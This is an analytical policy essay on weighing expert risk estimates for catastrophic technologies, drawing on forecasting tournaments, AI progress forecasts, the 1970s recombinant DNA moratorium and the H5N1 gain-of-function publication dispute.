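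The weights can also be unstable. A 2018 study of melting ice sheets used 20 experts and 16 calibration questions. When Cooke and colleagues left out each possible set of three questions in turn, eight of the experts received some weight at least once. For seven of those eight, the weight ranged from zero to 100%, depending on which questions were left out. Cooke and colleagues conclude that cross-validation supports the method but not any particular set of weights. For a board whose experts are split into two camps, the weights can decide whether the project goes ahead.

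The board also cannot score camps A and B by waiting to see whether the catastrophe happens. If it starts out equally confident in camp A's estimate of 0.1% and camp B's estimate of 10%, it would have to watch about 29 similar projects end safely before it was 95% confident in camp A's. If the estimates were instead 0.1% and one in a million, it would need nearly 3,000 safe projects to be as confident in the lower one. A single disaster would be strong evidence for the higher estimate, but it would come too late to guide the board's decision.

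### The 2022 tournament

In forecasting tournaments, participants at least estimate the probability of catastrophes directly. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022 and brought together 169 superforecasters and specialists in fields such as AI, nuclear weapons and biological risks. They answered questions about the next few years and the rest of the century, explained their reasoning, and could earn money by persuading others. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that the median specialist gave a 20% chance of a catastrophe by 2100 and a 6% chance of human extinction, compared with 9% and 1% for the median superforecaster. The two groups differed most on AI, with median extinction estimates of 3% for specialists and 0.38% for superforecasters.

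Four months of discussion hardly narrowed the gap. In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) suspect that people looked for evidence to confirm their views because nobody would check their distant forecasts any time soon. The participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run, and they overestimated how worried everyone else was. Some participants blamed the slow written threads, where replies could take more than a week. That probably isn't the full explanation, though, since the AI-risk project of 2023 used regular calls and changed opinions very little.

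The estimates may reflect who took part and how the organisers asked for them. About 42% of the specialists had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Many members of that movement worry about AI. People who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high ones for pandemics and nuclear war. They may have noticed something common to all three, such as weak governments, or they may simply have been more pessimistic.

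The effect of wording is more troubling. In an accompanying survey, the public's median estimate of extinction risk was 5% when the question asked for a percentage, but 1 in 15 million when it asked for odds. These estimates differ by a factor of 750,000, far more than the hundredfold gap between camps A and B. A member of the Institute's staff expected a much weaker effect on specialists and superforecasters, who are more used to thinking about such numbers. That is likely, but even a thousandth of the effect would turn 1% into about 0.001%.

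By mid-2025, the answers to 38 of the tournament's 172 questions were known. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, superforecasters and specialists had both underestimated AI progress, giving AI only a 2.3% and an 8.6% chance, respectively, of winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by then. They had also overestimated progress in climate technology, expecting green hydrogen to be cheaper than it was. The median of everyone's forecasts was considerably more accurate than a typical individual's, which supports pooling forecasts, but it was no more accurate than a simple rule that extended the current trend.

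People's accuracy on these questions also had almost no relation to their estimates of long-term risk. A board that used Cooke's method of giving more weight to the best near-term forecasters would therefore have learned almost nothing about which camp to believe. But thirty-eight questions is a small sample, and a link might still appear when the next batch of questions are resolved in 2030.

### What forecasters expected of AI

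The Forecasting Research Institute now surveys a standing panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public every month. In May and June 2026, it asked them to estimate the chance of an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity within five years. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives separate answers for two scenarios: a slow one, in which AI in 2030 is only a capable assistant, and a rapid one, in which it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical work.

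| Median expert's estimate | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| If AI progress is slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| If AI progress is rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

Splitting the question like this is useful because events will show which world we are in. Suppose one expert holds exactly the views in the last column and treats slow and rapid progress as the only possibilities. The overall risk by 2100 is then

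2% + 8% × (chance of rapid progress),

which reaches 4% when the chance of rapid progress is one in four. In the numerical example, a board should delay if the risk is above 4%. With those invented losses, it would only have to decide whether rapid progress is more likely than one in four. The 2% and the 10% are still guesses, but the board can check the remaining number against each new model.

A board should not expect experts to get the probability of an unprecedented disaster right the first time. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) scored 18 months of AI forecasts in October. Superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress most, AI experts had underestimated it less, and company leaders had slightly overestimated it.

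The worst forecasting errors were in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast was that AI would solve an open problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems, which each carry a million-dollar reward, in about 2054. The following year, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reported that the panel's median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem, or substantially help to solve one, by 2040. OpenAI published an AI-produced solution to one in September 2026. Todd, who had been more bullish than most, had given AI a 7% chance of solving one by the end of 2027.

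Newer forecasts went out of date almost as quickly. In spring 2026 the panel predicted how long a software task AI could complete with 80% reliability by the end of the year, measured by the time a human expert would need. The experts' median forecast was 3.4 hours. A model reached 3.1 hours before the survey closed, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*.

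Pooling estimates can't fix mistakes like these. Averaging cancels errors when some people guess too high and others too low, but here nearly everyone was wrong in the same direction. Experts in the same camp read the same papers and use the same models, so a board should assume they share some errors.

Not every AI forecast has been too slow, though. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reports that forecasts for the single year 2025 were mostly good. The median forecast for the best score on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, was 40%, and the actual best score was 40.7%. The main exception was Cybench, a test of hacking skills, where the forecast was 20 points too low. *AI 2027*, a scenario written in 2025, was too fast. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, estimated that measurable progress was at about 65% of the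 scenario's pace, and later raised that to 75%.

Faster progress in AI also doesn't mean that all its consequences will arrive sooner. Most forecasters expected AI to have little effect on economic growth and employment by now, and Todd thinks they were right. So someone who underestimated AI's mathematical ability did not necessarily underestimate the chance of disaster. But experts who thought rapid progress was unlikely, and who said it would make a catastrophe five times as likely, should now raise their overall estimates to be consistent.

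Todd's forecasts improved by the end of 2025, after the early misses had shown which trend AI was following, but nobody can correct a forecast for 2100 this way.

### When the calculation itself may be wrong

Risk estimates that come from a calculation can be extremely small. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) discusses fears that the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator at the CERN laboratory near Geneva, could create a black hole that would destroy the Earth. It reports that the physicist Michelangelo Mangano spoke of a probability below 10⁻⁴⁰.

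Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, explain why a board shouldn't take a figure like this at face value. A calculation gives the probability of disaster if the argument behind it is sound. The board needs the overall probability, which is

P(disaster) = P(disaster if sound) × P(sound) + P(disaster if flawed) × P(flawed).

Suppose a report puts the chance of disaster at one in a billion. The board thinks there is a one in a thousand chance that the report has a serious flaw, and a one in a thousand chance of disaster if it does. The possibility of a flaw then adds one in a million to the report's one in a billion, which makes the total about a thousand times the report's figure. If further analysis lowered that figure to one in a trillion, the total would hardly change.

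A one in a thousand chance that an argument is flawed is not a pessimistic estimate. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of papers if every paper received as much scrutiny as those in leading journals, and many flawed papers are never retracted. Long arguments also have more steps that could be wrong. A key safety argument for an earlier American collider had about 30 steps, so even a one in 10,000 chance of error at each step would mean about a 0.3% chance of an error somewhere in the argument.

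That argument did have a flaw, because it relied partly on the Earth and the stars having survived similar collisions in nature. Nobody would be left to observe the destruction of their own planet, so the Earth's survival is weaker evidence than it looks. The collider had been running for five years before Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed this out. Their corrected estimate was lower than the original, but a flaw can also hide a danger. In 1954, American physicists expected the Castle Bravo nuclear test to yield 4 to 8 megatons. It yielded 15 because of reactions in one form of lithium that they had ignored, and the fallout killed a Japanese fisherman.

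The weak point in the example is the second one-in-a-thousand figure, the chance of disaster if the report is flawed. Ord and colleagues concede that people have very little idea what this number should be for the Large Hadron Collider. If the board changed it to one in a million, the total chance of disaster would drop to about two in a billion, close to the report's figure. So the argument gives the board a good reason to distrust the report's one in a billion, but not a better number.

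A board can next ask for a second safety argument that shares no assumptions with the first, which is far more useful than a more precise estimate from the first. If each argument has a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, and the flaws are independent, the chance that both fail is one in a million. The later safety analysis for the Large Hadron Collider used three arguments, each of which would still apply if the ones before it failed. Ord and colleagues also recommend checking whether the same model correctly predicts smaller and more common accidents.

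The correction matters mainly for very small estimates. It might raise 10% to 10.001%, so it has little effect on the higher estimates in the AI dispute. Camp A's 0.1% is an intermediate case. Suppose the board sees a 10% chance that camp A's reasoning is wrong, and would believe camp B if so. The risk is then 0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 10%, or 1.09%, which is about eleven times camp A's figure but still below the 4% that would justify delay. To justify delay, the chance that camp A is wrong would have to exceed 39%. This is the same threshold as before, because that chance is the weight the board gives camp B's estimate.

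### Which numbers to ask for

*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) defends using rough and disputed probabilities, on the grounds that a board has nothing better when it must choose. This is right but incomplete. A board can't avoid choosing, since doing nothing is also a choice, but it can decide how much its choice depends on each number.

A board can responsibly ask experts for probabilities on questions that will be settled within a year or two, such as whether a model will pass a given hacking test by June or how many laboratory infections a country will report next year. Experts are often wrong about these, but the board will find out and can adjust how much it trusts them.

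Forecasts of smaller disasters allow the kind of check that Ord and colleagues recommend. The Institute's panel gave a median 62% chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage by 2050. The experts also gave a 25% chance that such an event, if it happens, will come by 2031. Together these imply roughly a 15% chance of an event by 2031, so one by then would not discredit the panel, but several would suggest that its estimates are too low.

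Conditional questions are also useful if the board can observe or choose the condition. Progress might be slow because powerful AI is hard to build, and that world could be safer for reasons that a pause would not reproduce. The experts' 2% and 10% therefore don't mean that slowing AI down would cut the risk to a fifth. The board should ask directly how delaying this project by a year would change the risk, and why.

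A board should not decide a close case on a single figure for the chance that AI or an engineered virus ends civilisation this century. It can still ask for one, to learn the experts' reasons and to see whether any answer they give would change the decision. If every figure from 0.5% to 20% supports the same decision, the board can act without knowing who is right. But if the decision depends on whether the risk is 3% or 5%, the record of elicitation and forecasting gives the board no basis for choosing between experts. Supporters of precaution and of staged decisions then have the better argument, because the board needs a default rule or a smaller first step.

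New evidence could change that. If the people who forecast 2030 most accurately share a view of the long-term danger, a board would have some reason to give them more weight. Studies that scored experts, years later, on the questions their clients cared about would show whether skill on calibration questions carries over. The easiest test would be for a board to ask half of its own experts for a percentage and the other half for odds. Even with ten people, an effect as large as the one in the public survey would be hard to miss.

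## Whether a pause buys knowledge: recombinant DNA, 1973 to the early 1980s

When experts' figures for an unprecedented disaster are unreliable, a board might reasonably wait for better evidence, but waiting helps only if the evidence arrives. In July 1974 a group of American molecular biologists asked scientists everywhere to put off certain experiments with recombinant DNA until their dangers were known. Those experiments stopped for seven months. Strict rules followed, and most of the rules had been dropped by about 1982. Many of the scientists who raised the alarm changed their minds during those years, but historians disagree about how much the evidence influenced them.

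### The letters of 1973 and 1974

In 1971 Paul Berg's laboratory at Stanford was preparing to put DNA from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters, into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning’s Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* (Yi, 2025) recounts that Berg's student Janet Mertz described the plan at a summer course, and her instructor, Robert Pollack, told Berg that the experiment might spread a cancer-causing gene through the population. Berg saw no real danger at first, but postponed the experiment. There was already some reassuring evidence, because several million people had received polio vaccine contaminated with SV40 and nobody had detected a change in cancer rates.

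The technique soon became much easier. An enzyme called EcoRI cuts DNA so that the loose ends stick to any other DNA cut in the same way. Fredrickson (1991), in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*, describes the reaction when Herbert Boyer explained this at the Gordon Conference on Nucleic Acids in June 1973. (Donald Fredrickson directed NIH for most of the controversy.) Two researchers asked the chairs, Maxine Singer and Dieter Söll, to hold a discussion of the hazards. The next morning, the scientists who were still there took about half an hour to vote to write to the National Academy of Sciences. The letter, which *Science* published that September, warned of hybrid viruses and plasmids "with biological activity of unpredictable nature". (A plasmid is a small ring of DNA that can pass between bacteria.)

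The academy asked Berg to take charge, and he gathered a few colleagues at MIT in April 1974. Their report, now known as the Berg letter, asked scientists to defer two kinds of experiment:

- making new plasmids that could give bacteria resistance to antibiotics, or an ability to produce toxins, that they did not already have;
- joining DNA from animal viruses, including tumour viruses, to plasmids or to other viral DNA.

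The Berg letter also asked NIH to set up an advisory committee and write guidelines, and called for an international meeting early in 1975. So the pause came with a date for reconsidering it and work to do in the meantime.

Nobody had the power to enforce the moratorium, but the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* reports that everyone observed it, despite many protests. The bacteriologist Roy Curtiss sent hundreds of colleagues a 16-page memorandum promising to stop his own experiments and arguing for tighter restrictions. In Britain, Ephraim Anderson, who had long worked on epidemics of gut infections, wished the request "had been presented less pompously".

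The pause proposed in the letter exempted most of molecular biology. In the numerical example, suppose a tenth of the work carries nine-tenths of the risk, and the board delays only that tenth. The loss from delay falls from 1 unit to 0.1. If a year's delay still halves the risk of the delayed work, the total risk drops by 45%, compared with 50% if the board had delayed everything.

| Probability used | Expected loss, proceed | Expected loss, delay everything | Expected loss, delay the riskiest tenth |
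|---|---|---|---|
| Camp A alone (0.1%) | 0.05 | 1.03 | 0.13 |
| Camp B alone (10%) | 5.00 | 3.50 | 2.85 |
| Ordinary average (5.05%) | 2.53 | 2.26 | 1.49 |
| Geometric mean of odds (1.04%) | 0.52 | 1.26 | 0.39 |

The two averages used to lead to opposite decisions, but now the selective pause comes out ahead on both. Camp B prefers it to a complete pause, and camp A loses only about 0.08 units by accepting it. But the experts have to agree on which tenth to delay.

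### What the first seven months produced

In February 1975 about 150 scientists, some 60 of them from outside the United States, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California. On the second day James Watson, who had helped launch the moratorium, called for an end to it. Singer immediately asked what had changed in six months.

No one knew much more about the hazards than before. The scientists had stopped many of the experiments that could have supplied answers. Fredrickson later wrote in a memoir that the Asilomar rules, too, "paradoxically hobbled determination of the actual risks".

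Some useful evidence already existed, but participants at the conference struggled to absorb it. Anderson and a British colleague presented experiments suggesting that K-12, the *E. coli* strain most laboratories used, was unlikely to pass plasmids to other gut bacteria. Anderson also asked the panel proposing rules for work with bacteria how many of its members had handled organisms that cause epidemics, and they admitted they had too little experience.

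The meeting produced a safer way to do the work. Sydney Brenner of Cambridge, England, led a session on *biological containment*, the use of bacteria, plasmids or viruses so disabled that they can't survive outside the laboratory. The idea was not completely new, but a group who worked on phages (viruses that infect bacteria) stayed up that night and had designed a safer phage on paper by morning.

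It also gave one dissenter a hearing. Andrew Lewis, an NIH virologist, refused to sign the animal-virus panel's report, which would have let most experiments go ahead under existing precautions for tumour viruses. He wanted those experiments delayed until safer carriers for the DNA were available. A day later the panel issued a new, unanimous report that endorsed biological as well as physical containment.

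On the last morning, Brenner suggested asking who agreed that work should proceed with safeguards and that "the pause is over". Nearly everyone agreed. Four or five people then voted against the organisers' provisional statement as a whole, including Watson and Stanley Cohen. Cohen objected to approving wording he had not seen.

### Rules that divided experts could accept

The day after the conference, NIH's new Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee met for the first time and adopted the provisional statement as interim rules for federally supported laboratories. Its full guidelines followed in mid-1976.

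Their central principle was that containment should match the estimated hazard. Physical containment ran from P1, close to ordinary good laboratory practice, up to P4. Biological containment depended on how severely the organism was disabled. Riskier experiments needed more of both, and scientists could not do the most dangerous ones. Scheffler notes that using both kinds amounted to admitting that organisms can escape from laboratories.

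Two barriers made it easier for experts to agree. Suppose one bacterium in a million escapes from a laboratory, and one in 100 million of those survives outside. If the two barriers fail independently, only one bacterium in 100 trillion gets through both. Someone who thinks the laboratory is a thousand times leakier still gets one in 100 billion. Scientists could therefore disagree widely about how often bacteria would escape, or about what an escaped organism would do, and still accept the same precautions. They mainly had to agree on which experiments were more worrying.

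One panel at Asilomar put every "shotgun" experiment, which uses fragments from an animal's entire set of genes, in the highest hazard class. This dismayed many researchers because few laboratories had the containment that class required. They argued about the categories until the final hour of the conference.

The scientists at Asilomar had expected standards to start high and change as they learned more about the risks. But the 1976 guidelines set out no clear procedure for revising the rules, according to LeRoy Walters, an ethicist who served three terms on the NIH committee and wrote the foreword to Fredrickson's memoir. A proposal to relax a rule could therefore look like an attempt to break it. Walters thinks the lack of a procedure caused more trouble between 1976 and 1978 than the strictness of the original rules.

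### What scientists learned, and how

In 1977 scientists met at Falmouth, Massachusetts, to assess the risks of using K-12, including whether foreign DNA could turn it into a dangerous gut pathogen. The meeting led scientists to conclude that this was not a serious hazard. Specialists in infectious disease largely agreed that K-12 could not even colonise a normal human gut. Fredrickson points out that the Asilomar panel's report had contained similar reasoning, but that the debate there moved too fast for people to reflect on it. So part of the benefit of the extra two years was that people who knew about epidemics gave the problem their attention. A board might get that attention much sooner by inviting such people to its first meeting.

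The conclusion about K-12 did not establish that all recombinant DNA work was safe. It did not cover work in hardier bacteria, and a harmless strain might still pass a harmful gene to another strain, although Anderson's evidence suggested this was unlikely.

NIH researchers led by Wallace Rowe and Malcolm Martin tested whether bacteria or phages carrying genes from a tumour virus could infect animals, the fear that had stopped Berg's experiment. They gave mice DNA from polyoma, a virus that infects mice, in several forms.

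*Biological activity of polyoma viral DNA in mice and hamsters* (Israel, Chan and colleagues, 1979) found that the viral DNA alone, when injected, was 10,000 to 100,000 times less efficient than the whole virus at infecting mice. A typical infective dose of the DNA was still only a thousandth to a ten-thousandth of a microgram, so injecting mice was quite a sensitive test for it. Mice that ate much larger amounts did not become infected.

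Chan and colleagues tested polyoma DNA carried inside a phage. Phages with one copy of the viral DNA never infected the animals. Injected material with two copies was at least ten million times less infectious than the virus, and nothing given by mouth caused an infection. Together, the two studies suggest that splicing the viral DNA into a phage made it at least 100 times less infectious than the bare DNA. This was evidence against a specific fear, and getting it required making recombinant DNA.

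The criticism concerns the choice of bacteria. The historian Susan Wright found a transcript of a 1976 NIH planning meeting, and a polemical article in Grist summarises it. According to the article, the virologists accepted that hardy bacteria would be a better scientific test but chose weakened ones, partly because they feared controversy and regulation of their own work. One said, "It's molecular politics, not molecular biology". The article also alleges that some animals developed tumours anyway and that the researchers played this down, but that claim is harder to assess from a second-hand account.

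The rules already required weakened bacteria for riskier experiments, so it made sense to test whether those bacteria were safe. But a good result couldn't show that scientists could safely stop using them. According to Grist, NIH told the press in 1979 that "this form of research is perfectly safe", which was far more than the experiment could show.

By about 1978, researchers had carried out more than 250 studies with recombinant DNA and found no sign of harm to people or the environment. In survival tests, unaltered organisms usually outcompeted their altered relatives. Scientists also found increasing evidence that similar combinations of DNA arise in nature.

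A record of 250 studies without visible harm all but rules out a 10% chance of such harm per study, but 250 studies are far too few to distinguish a 0.1% chance from zero. The studies were also done under containment, and any cancer they caused might take decades to appear.

Most of this knowledge came after the seven-month moratorium, from research that the rules slowed but allowed. The moratorium itself mainly gave scientists time to design precautions.

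### Who changed their minds

The guidelines hardly loosened until December 1978, when NIH made its first major revision. NIH then revised them roughly every three months. By about 1982 the NIH committee had handed most of the remaining oversight to local institutions. Walters estimates that Asilomar and the committee together delayed the research by two or three years at most.

Watson had turned against the moratorium by February 1975, before any of the later evidence, so Singer's change of mind is more informative. She had defended the pause against Watson, but by early 1979 she was complaining that NIH was relaxing the rules too slowly and that its committee was becoming like a "ponderous" regulator. A draft statement in the name of the 1974 letter's signers called their earlier fears "exaggerated and unwarranted", citing the 250 studies and the agreement about K-12. In 1980 and 1981 some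 of the Asilomar organisers supported replacing the compulsory guidelines with a voluntary code. Fredrickson and the committee's new chair, former congressman Ray Thornton, relaxed the rules further but kept the committee.

When people who raised an alarm withdraw it, their judgement deserves more weight than that of colleagues who never worried. But these scientists also had their own research to protect, and the draft statement was partly an argument against new federal laws. Someone who concludes that their own work now needs less regulation may be right, but a board should check with people who have less to gain.

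### Time for the public

In 1977 William Lowrance gave a House subcommittee another reason to go slowly. He recommended "pacing the research" so that, whatever the outcome, the public would have time to inquire, adjust and say what it wanted (testimony printed in House Committee on Science and Technology, *Science Policy Implications of DNA Recombinant Molecule Research*, 1977). By this argument, a slowdown could be worthwhile even if it revealed nothing new about the hazards, because the board would learn what people would accept.

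Lowrance did not think a formal comparison of risks and benefits could settle the matter. Recombinant DNA research ranged from trivial student exercises to unthinkably dangerous experiments, and researchers would discover some of the problems only by doing the work. He also doubted that an American ban would stop research elsewhere. He preferred voluntary restraint, case-by-case decisions, and continuing review that included people from outside genetics.

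The public did use some of the time. A citizens' panel in Cambridge, Massachusetts, added safeguards of its own, and Congress debated several bills but passed none. In late 1978 NIH widened the membership of its advisory committee at about the same time as it made the first big cuts to the rules. Walters describes this as a new social compact, in which the broader committee kept its central role in overseeing the research. A board that wants permission to loosen its rules might learn from this exchange of wider membership for looser rules.

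### Did evidence or pressure end the restrictions?

Many scientists regard the episode as a model of responsible restraint. In their editorial *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences*, Imperiale and Casadevall (2025) call the outcome "a remarkable success story". They accept that the original fears were greatly overstated, but credit the guidelines with giving scientists a way to learn and to reconsider the risks. Walters makes a stronger case for the pause by judging it on what people knew at the time. In 1973 or 1975 nobody had a firm basis for estimating the harm, so caution was reasonable even though the danger later turned out to be small.

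Wright (2016), in *Molecular Politics in a Global Economy*, argues instead that governments, companies, scientists and other social interests settled the dispute without resolving the technical problems. Sheldon Krimsky, who served on the Cambridge panel, criticised Asilomar for treating a broad social question as a technical one. Science for the People sent the conference an open letter saying that molecular biologists should not regulate the technology alone, but the participants did not formally discuss the letter.

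There is good evidence that the scientists wanted to keep control. Berg later said they "feared that a public debate would place crippling restrictions on molecular biology" (quoted in *Trust in Science*). On the last evening at Asilomar, lawyers warned the participants about liability and suggested that even the secretary of labor might write their rules. According to Fredrickson, this made the scientists more determined to reach an agreement. Russell (1984), in *The international politics and operational control of potentially dangerous technology*, studied the response in some 32 countries and found that scientists generally kept the dominant say despite political controversy.

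Money was involved earlier than most participants knew. Yi reports that Stanford applied for a patent on the basic technique in November 1974, during the moratorium, and that Boyer's efforts to commercialise the technique led to the founding of Genentech in 1976. Berg knew about the patent application before Asilomar and was horrified by it, according to the historian Cobb (2025) in *If Anything Can Happen, It Certainly Will*. Cobb says that the scientists' self-regulation would have looked self-serving if the news had come out. The race to clone the insulin gene later led researchers at the University of California, San Francisco, to break the new rules.

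Comparing countries does not clearly separate the effect of evidence from that of pressure. Wright's *Molecular Politics* compares the United States with Britain, where the advisory group included trade union representatives of laboratory workers. British and American policies differed between 1976 and 1978, even though scientists in both countries had access to the same research, so the choice of decision-makers probably mattered. The policies then converged. Walters sees governments relaxing their rules in parallel, as one would expect if they were all responding to the same reassuring results. But they were also competing for the same new industry, so the convergence fits Wright's explanation equally well.

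Scheffler connects the relaxation with the Reagan administration's enthusiasm for deregulation, but Reagan took office two years after the first major revision. Deregulation might explain why the later cuts came so quickly, but it can't explain why the relaxation began. The Falmouth conclusions and the clean laboratory record gave NIH good reason to relax the rules for E. coli K-12. Commercial and political pressure more plausibly explains why officials then treated limited evidence as a general assurance of safety.

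The narrow agenda left gaps that better laboratory evidence could not have filled. The historian Charles Weiner, quoted by GMWatch (2025), said the focus was "on the means, not the ends". The participants set aside the ethics of altering human genes and did not discuss biological weapons, apparently because a recent treaty had banned them. Cobb writes that members of the Soviet delegation were involved in a secret weapons programme at the time. Containment rules, which protect people from accidents, do not stop a government that intends to cause harm.

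But a broad agenda makes it harder to reach a decision. At the fiftieth-anniversary meeting at Asilomar in February 2025, about 300 people from six continents discussed weapons, artificial intelligence, conservation, Indigenous rights and much else. They could not agree on a single position, or even one for each theme, so they published 27 "entreaties", each of which needed support from only a tenth of the participants. The 1975 meeting could finish with a vote because the scientists had one limited question to answer. A board can keep its own question limited by giving weapons and ethics to other groups with their own deadlines, which nobody at Asilomar did.

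*Taking responsibility* (2025) argues that Asilomar's real legacy is its approach to scientific self-regulation, which people now hold up as a model. Before following that model, a board should ask whether its technology resembles recombinant DNA in the ways that mattered.

### Which technologies could copy this pause

The pause worked partly because the field was small and many of its members met regularly. It also helped that European scientists had a part in the rules. *Asilomar Across the Atlantic* (Cassata and de Chadarevian, 2025) describes how the European Molecular Biology Organization helped shape guidelines on both sides of the ocean.

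NIH and the National Science Foundation also funded most of the American work, so researchers who ignored the guidelines risked losing their grants. When Martin Cline of the University of California, Los Angeles, used recombinant DNA techniques on two patients without permission in 1980, Fredrickson imposed penalties that affected Cline's existing NIH grants and his chances of getting new ones. NIH had no such leverage over private companies, though many followed the guidelines voluntarily.

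Most importantly, scientists could study the hazard without causing the disaster they feared. They could use a weak strain of bacteria, test mice for infection, and begin with less worrying experiments.

| Circumstance | Recombinant DNA in the 1970s | Mirror life | Frontier AI in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few developers | Yes, in a close-knit field | Yes, so far | Few at the frontier, but rivals soon catch up |
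| Shared funders | Mostly two US agencies | Mostly research funders, so far | No, companies have competing investors |
| Hazard testable on a safe substitute | Yes, for many of the feared accidents | Only in part | Only in part |
| Little money at stake | At first | Yes, so far | No |

*Mirror life* means organisms built from molecules with the opposite "handedness" to those found in nature. Cobb reports that dozens of leading researchers have warned that mirror microbes might be devastating because we would have no defence against them. A moratorium would be easier to organise before a large industry exists, and Cobb thinks the argument should happen then. But researchers would learn less from experiments than they did in the 1970s, because they can't test a mirror microbe in mice until someone has made one. The case for holding back would have to rest on theory and on studies of a mirror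 microbe's components.

Experiments that make dangerous viruses more transmissible often depend on public money, so funders can stop much of the work. A weakened substitute is less useful in these experiments, because their purpose is often to find out what a dangerous virus can do.

Widespread access to tools for altering genes makes any new pause harder to enforce. Central Florida Public Media's *50 years after a seminal conference big questions about biotechnology remain* (2025) reports the view that a meeting like Asilomar could hardly happen again because these tools have become cheap and easy to obtain.

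AI has a few leading developers but no equivalent of NIH. A government that controlled access to computing power might have similar influence over them, though it would need other governments to do the same. AI companies also have far more money at stake than the Stanford biologists did in 1974.

The harder problem for AI is finding an equivalent of K-12, a system too weak to do serious damage but similar enough to a dangerous one for researchers to learn from it. A company that pauses its largest training run can still test monitoring and containment on existing models, much as biologists used their pause to design safer organisms. The camps disagree about whether researchers could learn anything about the next model from those tests. A board considering such a pause should expect better safeguards sooner than a reliable estimate of the danger, and should judge the length of the pause by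 how long the safeguards will take to build.

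## Whether expert advice can end the dispute: gain-of-function research, 2011 to 2026

Many of the scientists who warned about recombinant DNA withdrew their warnings within about six years. The dispute over gain-of-function research, which gives pathogens new or stronger properties, broke out in 2011 and is still going. The US government has taken a great deal of advice on it, including from the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), an international meeting, and a consulting firm that wrote a thousand-page risk assessment. Some of this advice changed minds on questions of fact, but it had much less effect on how much risk people would accept or whether they trusted the officials who had asked for it.

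### Two bird flu papers

In October 2011 members of the NSABB began reviewing two unpublished papers on H5N1, a bird flu that rarely infects people but is very dangerous when it does. Ron Fouchier of Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka of the University of Wisconsin had each produced a virus that could spread through the air between ferrets, which flu researchers use as stand-ins for humans. NIH had funded both projects.

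Scientific American's *Biosecurity Panel Flailed in Oversight of Mutant Bird Flu*, reprinted from Nature, describes the board's five and a half weeks of deliberation, with hundreds of emails and more than 24 hours of conference calls. On 21 November the board advised the journals to publish the conclusions but to share the methods and data only with approved scientists and health officials. It had never recommended such a restriction before. Arturo Casadevall, a microbiologist on the board, disliked censoring research but decided that the work was too easy to repeat. Michael Osterholm, a public health researcher, stressed that publication was irreversible.

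In February 2012 the World Health Organization (WHO) gathered 22 experts in Geneva, and they reached the opposite conclusion. They thought publishing both papers in full after a delay would do more for public health than rushing out a partial version, according to UN News' *Experts decide to delay publication of flu virus research after UN-organized talks* (2012). CIDRAP News' *WHO H5N1 study group extends moratorium, calls for full publication* (2012) reports only two dissenters on full publication: Paul Keim, the NSABB's acting chair, and Anthony Fauci, whose institute at NIH had helped fund the research.

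So two well-informed groups gave opposite advice within three months. The NSABB included specialists in law and national security as well as biology, while most of the WHO group in Geneva were flu researchers, including Fouchier and Kawaoka. Peter Sandman, a risk communication consultant, told CIDRAP News that having so many scientists would incline the WHO group against restrictions, as would the WHO's wish to protect a fragile agreement on sharing virus samples. He considered how safe is safe enough to be "a values question for society".

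The NSABB met again on 29 and 30 March to consider revised versions. It voted unanimously to recommend publishing Kawaoka's paper in full, and 12 to 6 to recommend publishing Fouchier's after some scientific clarifications. The board cited several pieces of new information:

- the authors had clarified how dangerous their viruses were, and Fouchier explained that ferrets that caught his virus through the air had not died;
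- unpublished data from the field suggested that knowing about particular mutations could improve surveillance of wild viruses;
- officials had given the board a classified security briefing.

Members also heard that withholding the results could damage international cooperation on flu. NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) describes how the two sides interpreted Fouchier's revised paper.

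| Question | Majority (12) | Minority (6) |
|---|---|---|
| Could someone soon misuse the paper to cause harm? | Apparently not | Yes |
| Was the virus both airborne and highly dangerous? | Apparently not | Apparently yes |
| Would publication help surveillance? | It may | Probably not soon, and it could distract people from more important mutations |

Better information resolved the question of Kawaoka's paper, as advisers hope it will. His virus was clearly the less dangerous of the two, and members who had wanted to withhold the details changed their minds. But members disagreed about what Fouchier's paper showed, even though they all had the same paper. David Relman, a Stanford microbiologist who voted against publication, said he had too little time to assess new data that no outside scientist had reviewed. Keim said that even the 12 were uneasy about how dangerous Fouchier's virus was.

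That was a question of fact, and the board could have asked independent reviewers to examine it before voting. The papers had already been delayed four months, so a few more weeks would not have mattered much.

### A vote between different options

The board's options changed between November and March, so the March vote was not simply a change of mind. In November, members could recommend publishing the papers without the sensitive details. By March, NIH director Francis Collins was telling them that export controls and freedom-of-information laws made it impossible to set up a system for selective release quickly, so they could only recommend publishing in full or not at all.

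A member might have preferred withholding the details to publishing everything, and publishing everything to publishing nothing. She would then have voted for restriction in November and for full publication in March without changing her view of the danger. Keim and several others said afterwards that they would still have preferred controlled access. The 12 votes therefore don't show that 12 experts had been reassured. If officials remove an option between two votes, they should ask members to vote on the old options too, to show whether the evidence or the loss of an option changed the result.

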